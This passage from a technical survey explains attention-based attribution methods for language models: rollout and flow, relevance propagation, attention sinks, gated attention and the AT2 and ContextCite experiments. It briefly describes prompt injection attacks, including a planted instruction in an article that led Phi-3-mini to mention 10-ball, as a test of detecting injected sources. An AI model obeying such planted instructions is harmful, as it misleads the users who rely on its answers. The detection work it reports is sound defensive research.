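
Tokens mixed mostly with their neighbours, although distant tokens gained influence in later layers. Scores for passages in an attention log are therefore more reliable than scores for words. A weight on a date that has absorbed the name beside it still identifies the right sentence, although a weight on a pronoun that has absorbed a name from an earlier page identifies the wrong one.

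### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to follow the weights back through the layers to the input. A layer adds the output of its heads to the vector already at each position. If *V* holds the vectors and *A* the weights averaged over heads, and if one ignores every other transformation, the layer computes

$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + A^{\ell} V_\ell = (A^{\ell} + I)\,V_\ell$$

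Each row of *A* + *I* adds up to 2, so halving it turns the entries back into shares. Attention rollout multiplies the resulting tables:

$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^{1}$$

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each entry of *R* is a sum over all paths from an output position to an input token, where each path contributes the product of the shares along it.

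Take two layers and three tokens, and let the third token be the current one. Suppose the adjusted table of layer 1 is

$$\hat{A}^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 & 0 \\ 0.10 & 0.10 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the current token gives the three positions weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Halving these and adding 0.5 for its own position gives 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. Three paths lead back to token 1:

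- directly, with 0.05 × 1 = 0.05;
- through position 2, with 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18;
- through position 3, with 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055.

Token 1's total is 0.285. The same calculation gives token 2 a score of 0.275. Token 1 scores slightly higher, although its weight in layer 2 was an eighth of token 2's, because position 2 had taken much of its content from token 1.

Attention flow treats the shares as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the output position to each input token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. For token 1 the paths carry 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10, or 0.55 altogether:

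| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in layer 2 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Rollout | 0.285 | 0.275 | 0.440 |
| Flow | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.550 |

Flow scores do not add up to 1, and they distinguish less sharply between tokens. In deeper models the paths share connections, so computing flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm. The amount of computation can grow with the fourth power of the text length, compared with the square for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments because flow was too slow to compute.

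Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared the scores with ablation, replacing one word at a time with an "unknown" token, and with gradients. The average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences were as follows:

| Score | Ablation, layer 1 | Ablation, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
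|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow are clearly better than raw attention in the last layer, but raw attention in the first layer, where each position still represents its own token, does nearly as well as either. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model, the methods barely differed. For sentiment, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

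The models in these tests had no mask to stop positions from attending to later tokens. Models that write text do have one, so more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones, and both methods favour the early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using the methods on such models. Depth causes another problem, because after 32 layers the path on which information stays at its own position throughout has a weight of 0.5³², or about two parts in ten billion, regardless of how much of the original vector survives.

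Rollout also treats all value vectors as equally long and ignores their directions. It leaves out the feed-forward networks, which change the vectors after every attention step. Like average attention, it hides differences between heads. It also doesn't take the output into account. If a model gives "Paris" and "Lyon" similar probabilities, the rollout scores are the same for both words, even if different passages support them.

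### Tracing one output token backwards

Relevance and gradient methods start from the output instead. Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the model's score for one output token and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. The total relevance *R* should stay the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_j R_j^{\ell} = \sum_k R_k^{\ell+1}$$

If the output score in the width-1 example is the head's output of 0.5815 and the weights stay fixed, the three tokens account for about 11%, 42% and 46% of it.

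*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the method to transformers to identify which heads mattered, but did not trace relevance all the way back to the input. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combined relevance with gradients for each head and removed negative contributions. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions still skipped the feed-forward networks.

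AttnLRP, published in 2024, also has rules for attention and normalisation layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses these rules and contrasts them with plain gradients, which can shrink or explode over many layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to compute relevance scores in one backward pass by changing the gradient rules and multiplying the result by the input.

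Even when the tokens' shares add up to a constant total, a token's share may not match the effect of removing it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about this mismatch, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies the treatment of position as what was missing.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, carry a direction backwards rather than a quantity. They begin with the vector that raises the score of the chosen output token, and work out at each layer which change would raise it. If *g* is that direction at a head's output, the head affects the score in two ways. Token *i* contributes *a*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ) · *g* through its value vector. It also competes for weight, and the effect of slightly raising its attention score is

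$$\delta_i = a_i\,\big(f(x_i) - y\big)\cdot g$$

where *y* is the head's output. In the example, with *g* = 1, this gives −0.32, 0.10 and 0.22. Token 1 has the largest weight, yet more attention to it would lower the score, because it would displace the more useful tokens.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by blanking the highest-ranked tokens, and separately by blanking everything else. A good ranking makes the correct answer improbable in the first case and keeps it probable in the second. The table gives the difference between the two results, averaged over different numbers of tokens:

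| Method | Factual sentences | Questions on a paragraph (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Input × gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Average attention did well at finding an answer in a paragraph. It slightly outperformed the new method when the test blanked only the top tokens, which is the setting closest to the top-*k* drop. The SQuAD answers had at most two words, so the evidence was usually in one place. Average attention fell far behind on film reviews, where many words share the evidence. Rollout did worse than average attention on all three tasks, and worse than random on the factual sentences. Despite its gains on the small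 verb model, rollout is a poor choice for a model like this one.

Layer-wise Target Propagation needs one forward and one backward pass. It took 129 seconds on the SQuAD test, while activation patching, which reruns the model for each component, took 5,371. Its peak memory was 17.5 GB, compared with 15.6 GB for activation patching. Long contexts are harder because the published algorithm stores the attention weights of every layer. For 10,000 tokens on this model, those weights take up 205 GB, unless the program recomputes them one layer at a time. The method also explains the output token's raw score, not its probability, so it can miss a source that helped by making other words less likely.

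*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) presents Grad-ELLM, a method that scores a token in each layer by multiplying its attention, its value vector and the gradient of the output score. The method sets negative results to zero and replaces the softmax weights with a flatter version so that a few very large weights do not dominate.

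Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an existing test of faithfulness, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. The test keeps more words for methods that give higher average scores, which makes those methods look better. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words for random scores and 17 for last-layer attention, and it rated random scores higher, at 0.132 against 0.052. Huang and Chan rescaled the attribution scores so that the expected number of words kept was the same for every method.

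After this correction, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on the test that removes important words, scoring 0.919 and 0.520 on the two models. Last-layer attention averaged 0.768 and 0.507, and random scores averaged 0.779 and 0.499. Grad-ELLM's large lead on the first model comes from one of the five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, last-layer attention would be slightly ahead. On the test that keeps important words, no method was clearly best, and most methods beat random scores only when at least half the words remained.

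*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that attention scores, including rollout, do not directly measure causal influence, and favors gradients for that reason. The results above show that attention scores are not always worse than gradients in practice.

In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored tokens using only attention weights, based on how consistently each token receives the highest weights across layers. They report that this is about as faithful as more complex methods, with 22% less GPU memory and 30% less latency. This score needs no gradients, so an analyst could compute it from a saved log if the log keeps the layers separate.

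## Weight that goes to first tokens and punctuation

In many models, the largest entries in an attention log are for tokens irrelevant to the decision. A head often gives more than half of its weight to the first token of the context, and full stops, commas and line breaks also receive a lot. Anyone who turns the log into attribution scores has to decide how to handle these tokens, which are called attention sinks.

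### How the sinks came to light

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to run a chatbot indefinitely without its key-value cache growing. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the cache's size, but models broke down as soon as the first tokens left it. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a perfect model would score 1.

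| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model needed tokens in the first four positions, but which tokens they were made little difference. The StreamingLLM system therefore keeps the first four tokens permanently, along with a moving window of recent ones. It stayed stable on texts of four million tokens.

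Removing the first tokens ruins the model's output, but replacing them with line breaks changes little. The first tokens influence the output without supplying any content, so a removal test would give them a very high attribution score that doesn't help explain any particular answer. Experimenters who ablate sources should leave the first token in place.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama-3.1-405B went to the first token of a typical prompt. Heads that gave this token more than 0.8 of their weight on average made up 46% of the heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, used a threshold of 0.3 and found that 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B exceeded it.

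### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Xiao and colleagues attribute the weight on first tokens to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for the surplus because every later token can attend to it. For the surplus not to distort the head's output, the first token should have a short value vector, as BERT's separators do.

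The key and value vectors fit this account. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than other tokens'. Its keys were also short, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gave them high scores. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start token. In their example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

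The meaning of the text has little effect on how much weight the first token gets. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama-3-8B random tokens, 91% of the heads still gave the first token enough weight to pass their threshold. When they repeated a single token throughout, no heads did, because every position then had the same vector and nothing distinguished the first from the rest.

Sinks form early in training. In a model with about 60 million parameters, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and grew stronger from then on. They did not form when there was too little training data. Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid in place of the softmax, so that a head's weights no longer had to sum to 1. No sinks formed in these models, which is the most direct evidence that requiring the weights to sum to 1 causes sinks.

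Barbero and colleagues suggest that idle heads might be useful because they limit how much information each layer mixes between tokens. Too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" disturbed the vectors of other tokens much more when the start token was absent. Mixing increases with context length, and small models trained on longer texts did develop more sinks, while those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost none. This explanation is compatible with the softmax one.

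Some sinks may do more than absorb attention from idle heads. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. A large weight is good evidence of an idle head when the value vector is short, but not on its own. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) therefore adds a condition on the length of the value vector and tests its explanation by intervention.

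### Removing a sink that takes 0.7 of the weight

Suppose a context consists of a start token and two passages. One head gives the start token 0.7 of its weight, and another gives it 0.1:

| | Start token | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Start token removed, average rescaled | – | 0.45 | 0.55 |
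| Start token removed, each head rescaled before averaging | – | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Removing the start token from the average leaves passage B ahead, whether or not the analyst rescales the result. Rescaling each head before averaging puts passage A ahead, because it multiplies head 1's remaining weights by 3.3 and head 2's by only 1.1. If the start token's value vector is close to zero, head 1 contributed little to the output, yet this method counts it as much as a head that contributed fully. It is safer to drop the start token and leave the other weights as they are. This also preserves the total weight on the passages, which is 0.60 here. The robot arm's safety filter lost the equivalent total by taking its softmax over the image alone.

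The mistake is larger if the sink is part of a source. Without a separate start token, the first word of passage A would probably become the sink, and passage A would score 0.67. In a chat application, the system prompt usually comes first, so the sink's weight would be attributed to it.

*DAWN* (2026) warns of the same misreading in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Their sinks can move from one pass to the next, so a fixed rule about the first token does not identify them.

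### Gates and learned sink terms

If sinks exist because a head can't spend less than its whole weight, a design that lets it spend less should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(x W_g)$$

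Here *y* is the head's weighted sum of value vectors, *x* is the vector entering the layer, *W*_g is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A head with nothing to contribute can close its gate. The researchers trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates:

| Gate | Weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One for each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
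| One for each head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same gates for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Cannot close below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last row supports the idle-head account especially well, since a gate that never closes by more than half leaves the sink almost intact. Gates on the value vectors are also a poor substitute, because they depend on the earlier tokens and cannot adjust to the current one.

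According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a quarter of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use full attention, and those layers have an output gate of this kind. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from models that use softmax attention throughout, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, while newer models have other designs and longer contexts.

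Gates make a log look cleaner, but the log also has to record their values. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the gate acts after the softmax, so the weights still sum to 1. Suppose head 1 had a gate instead of a sink. It could give the passages weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and set the gate to 0.3, which produces the same output as passage weights of 0.24 and 0.06 with the rest on a start token whose value vector is zero. A log without the gate would contain only 0.8 and 0.2, and averaging them with head 2's weights could rank the wrong passage first.

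If each head has one gate, the logger must record one extra number per head for each generated token. A single number is not enough when each entry has its own gate, because the gates change both the length and direction of every value vector, and do so differently for each generated token. A logger that corrects weights for vector length therefore can't store just one length per context token.

Another remedy is to add a token that absorbs the surplus attention. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra learned token at the start of every text. Its perplexity was 18.01 with only that token and the latest 1,023 in the cache, while an ordinary model had to keep at least two initial tokens to reach 18.05. They also tried adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are zero, but that model still relied on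 other initial tokens.

The added number can also be learned. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses a learned term *b* and proves that it amounts to a gate on the ordinary weights:

$$\tilde a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} = a_i \cdot \sigma\big(\mathrm{lse}(s) - b\big)$$

The *s*ᵢ are the attention scores, the *a*ᵢ are the ordinary softmax weights, and lse is the log-sum-exp. If *b* exceeds lse by 0.85, the factor is 0.3, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.24 and 0.06. The factor doesn't change how tokens rank within a head, but it can change how they rank in an average over heads. A program that recomputes weights from saved queries and keys therefore has to include *b*.

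### Raising attention to function words

Sinks show that a token can receive a lot of weight and contribute little. Dangal and Shakya asked whether giving tokens more weight makes them contribute more. They studied articles, common prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens, in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, two Llama-3.2 models and, for one test, the small distilgpt2. They ran six experiments:

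1. Average attention fell steeply with distance and then levelled off. In three models, it was 82% to 92% lower at 80 tokens than at five.
2. Replacing function tokens with line breaks did consistently more harm than replacing random content words only for prepositions in OPT-1.3B.
3. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries did less harm than inserting random words. In GPT-2, at 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of a target word by 0.007 and the random words by 0.029.
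4. In ordinary text, about 96% to 98% of positions were within the estimated range of a function token.
5. Raising attention to function tokens brought no consistent improvement.
6. Models had to recall one name among three distractors. OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials at 80 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%.

The fifth experiment was the causal test. Before the softmax, the researchers added a fixed number to the score of every function token, in all layers and heads. They tried 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. With the largest, average attention to function tokens rose by 16% to 24%. The table gives the effects in percentage points, where a positive number means less degradation with distance:

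| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain; 0.33 at best |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help because of what the model has computed at their positions, not because of the attention they receive. That would explain why inserting a comma can help when extra attention to existing commas does not, since a new comma gives the model another position to compute at. The explanation is not certain, because the intervention acted in every layer and therefore also changed what later layers computed at the existing positions.

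The evidence is also limited because the largest model has 3.2 billion parameters and the harmful result rests on two seeds. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the most important null results are at 40 to 90 tokens, where a sink might have absorbed the change.

The shift was also modest for such a large bias. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, which would raise function tokens' share of a head's weight from 20% to 65%. And the experiment only increased attention to these tokens. A model may already attend to them as much as is useful, in which case adding attention would not help even though removing it would hurt. Lowering the scores would test this.

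The sixth experiment adds little. Attention declined less in OPT than in Llama, and OPT recalled more. Dangal and Shakya take this gap between the models as evidence that the decline in attention does not predict recall, but one would expect the same result if the decline did matter. Both models did better at longer distances, where average attention was lower, which somewhat supports their claim. But the longer distances also placed the facts further apart, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

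### Full stops as noise or as summaries

Researchers disagree about what to do with separators such as full stops and line breaks. *MindGuard* (2025), a defence for AI agents, filters out tokens that receive a lot of attention evenly from many positions, on the assumption that they are sinks. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) assume instead that a separator holds a summary of the text before it.

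To test this, they let Llama-3-8B-Instruct attend only to the first three tokens, the latest 256 and all separators. The model kept less than half of its key-value cache. They compared this with keeping more recent tokens or every fourth token in place of the separators:

| Tokens kept | Maths problems (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| First, latest 256 and separators | 77.2% | 64.7% |
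| First, latest 256 and every fourth token | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| First and latest 380 | 70.9% | 63.4% |

Separators were clearly more useful than arbitrary tokens. But a maths problem usually fits within the latest 256 tokens, so the separators mostly replaced the worked examples earlier in the prompt. A test in which the model had to find one fact in a long text is better evidence. The method usually succeeded even though it had discarded the words stating the fact, while StreamingLLM failed.

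*LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words from the input lowered accuracy, most of all on long texts with scattered facts. The result doesn't show why these tokens matter, because deleting them removes both grammatical cues and any attention sinks among them.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether three models rely on punctuation by changing the vectors inside them. They gave each model facts and rules, followed by a question. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, setting the vectors for full stops and question marks to zero ruined the answers, while setting all the others to zero did not, so the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient. This held for one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and for none in Gemma. The GPT-2 result is largely due to the question mark, which came at the end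 of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

In another experiment, the vector at a text's first full stop was replaced with the one from a second text, and the model was then asked about the second text's first sentence. The DeepSeek model's answers matched the second text about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, and about 20% at other layers. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma hardly responded. So whether the vector at a full stop carries its sentence's content seems to depend on the model and the layer.

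A stricter version of the swap would separate the two explanations. Take a long text containing the sentence "The parcel is in Leeds." and a copy that says York, and ask the model where the parcel is. The predictions for the Leeds text are:

| Change | If the full stop is only a sink | If it holds the sentence's content |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the full stop from later tokens | The answer may get worse | The answer may get worse |
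| Hide the sentence's words but not the full stop | The model cannot tell Leeds from York | It answers Leeds |
| Also replace the full stop's keys and values with those from the York text | The model still cannot tell | It answers York |

Hiding the full stop, the test closest to ordinary ablation, cannot show whether it is a sink or a summary, because removing a sink also disturbs the model. The other two changes leave the full stop in place and vary only the information that could have reached it. Researchers can repeat these two changes for individual heads, since a full stop may be a sink for some heads and a summary for others.

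If full stops hold content, the attention weight they receive should be credited to the sentences they end, and deleting it would remove evidence from the log. If they are attention sinks, keeping that weight would favour passages with many short sentences. A logger that sums weights by source can store the separators' share of each sum separately, so the decision to keep or delete it can wait until someone has tested the model.

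## Learning which attention heads to trust: the AT2 experiments

Average attention counts every head equally, while the robot arm's safety filter used a single head, chosen because it usually attended to the right object. Attribution with Attention (AT2) instead learns a coefficient for each head from ablations, so the heads whose attention weights best predict the effect of removing a source get the largest coefficients. AT2 builds on ContextCite, an earlier method that runs dozens of ablations for every answer, and is designed to match ContextCite's accuracy with much less computation.

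### ContextCite fits a linear model to each answer

For each answer, ContextCite repeatedly removes a random subset of the sentences in the context, dropping each sentence with probability one half, and computes the language model's probability of the answer. It then fits a linear model to these probabilities and uses the coefficients as attribution scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues predict the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the probability *p* itself, because a sum of coefficients can take any value but a probability cannot. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 2.20, 0 and −2.20. They fit the model with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. With *m* runs, the scores *w* and a constant *b* minimise

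$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\mathrm{logit}\,p_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where logit *p*ⱼ is the log-odds of the answer in run *j*, and *v*ⱼᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present in that run and 0 if not.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 runs, but LASSO can find a good solution if most of the coefficients are close to zero. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

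A model's statements commonly depend on only a few sentences of the context. A sentence counted as important if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. For 95% of the statements tested, at most 11 sentences of a news article, or six of a Wikipedia article, were important. This count misses evidence that appears in more than one sentence, because removing one of them leaves the evidence in the others.

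With 32 runs per answer, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods tested, including removing one sentence at a time. It also ranked planted instructions as the most influential source in over 95% of prompt injection attacks. It could fail to rank an instruction first when the instruction changed only a detail of the answer. In one case, an article about a pool player contained a planted instruction to talk about 10-ball. Phi-3-mini mentioned 10-ball in an answer that otherwise drew on the article, and ContextCite ranked the planted sentence in the top three but not first.

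Average attention did better than the other attention-based scores in these tests, including attention rollout. It came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but not with Phi-3-mini. Either Phi's attention weights did not reflect what the model used, or averaging over heads had hidden the useful heads.

### Heads differ in what they attend to

A year later, Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrated the second possibility with Phi-3.5-mini, a newer version of the model. They gave it a report of an American football game in which the kicker Neil Rackers scored field goals from 27, 21 and 25 yards. When asked for his shortest field goal, the model answered 21 yards, then added a sentence listing all three distances.

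For that added sentence, head 4 of layer 19 gave high weights to the three numbers, while head 22 of layer 6 and head 10 of layer 25 gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads can obscure the weights from heads like the first, because many heads behave like the other two.

Earlier work had found that heads specialise. Wu and colleagues identified "retrieval heads", which copy information from the context. Chuang and colleagues found that some heads are more useful than others for detecting hallucinations, here meaning statements that the context does not support. Attention sinks are another reason to treat heads differently, because a head that puts most of its weight on the first token has little left for the sources.

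### One coefficient per head

Let *a*_ℓh(*s*) be the weight that head *h* of layer ℓ gives to source *s*, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the decision. The AT2 score is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where *θ*_ℓh is the head's coefficient. If all the coefficients are equal, the ranking is that of average attention. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 coefficients, and any of them can be negative.

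Training learns the coefficients as follows:

1. The model writes a response to a prompt with a context. One sentence of the response serves as the decision.
2. The program keeps each source with probability one half and masks the others from every head in every layer. It computes the probability of the sentence, then repeats this with new random masks, for 32 in all.
3. For each mask, it adds up the AT2 scores of the sources that remain. This sum is the predicted effect.
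4. It measures the correlation between the 32 predictions and the 32 actual log-odds, and adjusts the coefficients to raise it.

The same coefficients have to serve all *n* training examples, so the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_j\Big(\sum_s v_s^{(j)}\,\tau(s),\ \mathrm{logit}\,p(Y \mid v^{(j)})\Big)$$

where corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over the masks *j* of example *e*, and *v* marks the sources that each mask keeps. The attention weights inside *τ* always come from the run with the full context. Training starts with equal coefficients, so any improvement over average attention comes from the ablations.

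Correlation ignores scale, so the scores only compare sources within one decision. If one answer depends heavily on its context and another comes almost entirely from memory, the training doesn't require the second answer's scores to be lower. The most influential source for a decision can therefore get a high score even if no source influenced that decision much. ContextCite's coefficients don't have this problem, because they estimate changes in log-odds.

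### Two heads and two passages

Take again the two heads that divided their attention between a start token and two passages. Head 1 gave passages A and B weights of 0.24 and 0.06, and head 2 gave them 0.30 and 0.60. Average attention ranks B first, with 0.33 against 0.27. The table adds invented probabilities for an answer that depends mostly on A:

| Passages kept | Probability of the answer | Log-odds | Average attention | Head 1 only | Learned coefficients |
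|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.237 |
| A | 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.219 |
| B | 0.15 | −1.73 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with log-odds | | | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last column uses a coefficient of 1 for head 1 and −0.07 for head 2. The scores are 0.24 − 0.07 × 0.30 = 0.219 for passage A and 0.06 − 0.07 × 0.60 = 0.018 for passage B. Because head 2's coefficient is negative, its attention is slight evidence against a passage's importance in this example.

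With only two passages, two coefficients can produce almost any pair of scores, so the near-perfect fit here is not evidence that the method works. In real training, the 1,024 coefficients have to fit thousands of different texts, and they succeed only if they also work on texts outside the training data.

### Results on three models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two tasks. The first is to trace a response to the supplied context. The second is to trace a reasoning model's final response to both the context and the "thoughts" the model wrote first.

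| Task | Models | Test data | General training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail); questions on several passages (HotpotQA, MS MARCO) or a Wikipedia article (Natural Questions) | Dolly 15k, a set of varied instructions |
| Thoughts | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Questions that require reasoning about a paragraph (DROP); opinion questions on global issues (Global Opinions QA) | AGIEval, problems in law, logic and maths |

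The AT2 experiments used 400 examples from each test dataset and scored every sentence of a response separately, first with sentences as sources and then with single tokens. The measures were the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. One version of AT2 was trained on the general data and another on examples of the task itself. Both were compared with average attention, the size of the gradient at each source's tokens, and ContextCite's method with 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations per answer.

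AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient. It performed about as well as ContextCite's method did with many ablations, but used none on the test answers. The same was true for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Phi's attention weights therefore contained the information, but weighting all heads equally had obscured it.

In the field-goal example, AT2 trained on the general data highlighted much the same tokens as 256 ablations did, all related to the sentence about the three kicks. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. The head with the largest AT2 coefficient attended to clearly relevant tokens, while the one with the coefficient closest to zero attended elsewhere.

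Coefficients learned from general data did about as well as those learned from the task itself. The coefficients also worked when the sources were whole sentences, although all training used single tokens as sources.

The linear datamodeling score somewhat favours AT2, because it measures the correlation between predicted and actual effects of random ablations, and AT2's training maximises nearly the same quantity. ContextCite's method has the same advantage, since it also learns from random ablations. The top-5 drop is a more independent check, and AT2 did well on it too.

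The useful heads are in different layers in different models. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, but in Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen model they were spread more evenly over all layers. A log that saves only the middle layers might therefore work for Phi and miss much of the signal in Llama.

### Removing the passages with low scores

Attribution scores can also improve an answer. HotpotQA questions require information from two passages, and most of the other passages are distractors. Models did substantially better when they saw only the two relevant ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had models answer from the full set, scored the passages with a version of AT2 trained on HotpotQA, and then had the models answer again from only the highest-ranked passages. They measured the answers' F1 score on 4,000 questions.

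Keeping the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the answers. AT2's ranking worked better than ranking by average attention or by 32 ablations per question, and it took less than one extra run of the model.

This is good evidence that the scores are useful, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. If a distractor had caused a wrong first answer, a faithful method would rank the distractor highly and keep it for the second attempt. A method does well on this test by finding the passages the model should use, which are often but not always the ones it did use.

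### What the training costs

Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each takes 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per answer, so AT2 uses less total compute after about 2,000 answers, or after 250 if the alternative is 256 ablations per answer. With 10,000-token contexts, which are much longer than those in the actual training data, training would take about nine hours on one H100 at roughly half a second per pass.

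Once trained, AT2 can score a decision from saved attention weights with almost no computation. Recomputing the weights from the hidden states takes less than half as long as a forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass, in tests with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that saving the hidden states adds no overhead. That may be true if the states stay in GPU memory, but copying them to main memory slowed the models down in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

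If the coefficients are known in advance, the logger can combine the heads immediately and keep only one number per source. For 50 sources, this reduces the log from 0.10 MB to 100 bytes per generated token, but nobody can reweight the heads later.

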